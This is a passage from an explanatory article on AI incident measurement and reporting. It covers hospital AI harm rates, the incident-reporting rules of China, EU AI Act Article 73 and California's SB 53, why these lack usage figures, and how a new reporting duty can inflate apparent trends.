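A developer could halve the first rate by making the system produce twice as many background alerts that nobody reads. Santoro thinks AI-informed decisions can be measured if hospitals record when AI informed a decision, though most medical record systems don't do this yet. He adds that even a perfect rate cannot show that AI caused the harm, since some patients would have come to harm anyway. Showing causation requires a comparison with care given without AI. He also wants separate denominators by race, gender, insurance and type of care.

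### What reporting laws require

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring reports of incidents with general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that the Act's reporting provisions would start that August, though the European Commission had proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

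California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers must give the date, describe what happened, explain why it qualifies and state whether they were using the model internally.

Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires incident reports to include usage figures. An authority could therefore have a complete list of serious incidents and still be unable to calculate a rate. Abraham and colleagues want Article 73 to cover all types of incidents, and they want reports to include details of the system and its use. The simplest addition would be a regular report of how much people used each system, broken down by type of use, even when there were no incidents.

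The thresholds in these laws are also high. An invented citation in a lawyer's brief would normally fall outside both, as would most bad advice from a chatbot. Narrow definitions make reports easier to compare, but they also mean fewer reports. If an authority received 3 reports in one year and 6 in the next, the ratio of 2 would have a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 8, even before any adjustment for growing use.

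The number of people who report incidents depends partly on what happens after they report. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary system meant for learning will not work if companies fear that their reports will lead to fines. Few systems in other industries manage to combine learning with punishment, and the US aviation regulator runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. If an AI regulator introduced fines, reports could fall while harm stayed the same.

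A new legal duty to report incidents can make harm seem to jump on the day it begins. Suppose the editors of a database built from news stories find 40 incidents of some kind in the year before the duty starts and 44 in the year after, when companies report 400 to the regulator. Comparing 400 with 40 would suggest a tenfold rise, but the news-based count rose by 10 percent. That count has its own gaps, but continuing it for a few years would show how much of the jump came from the law.
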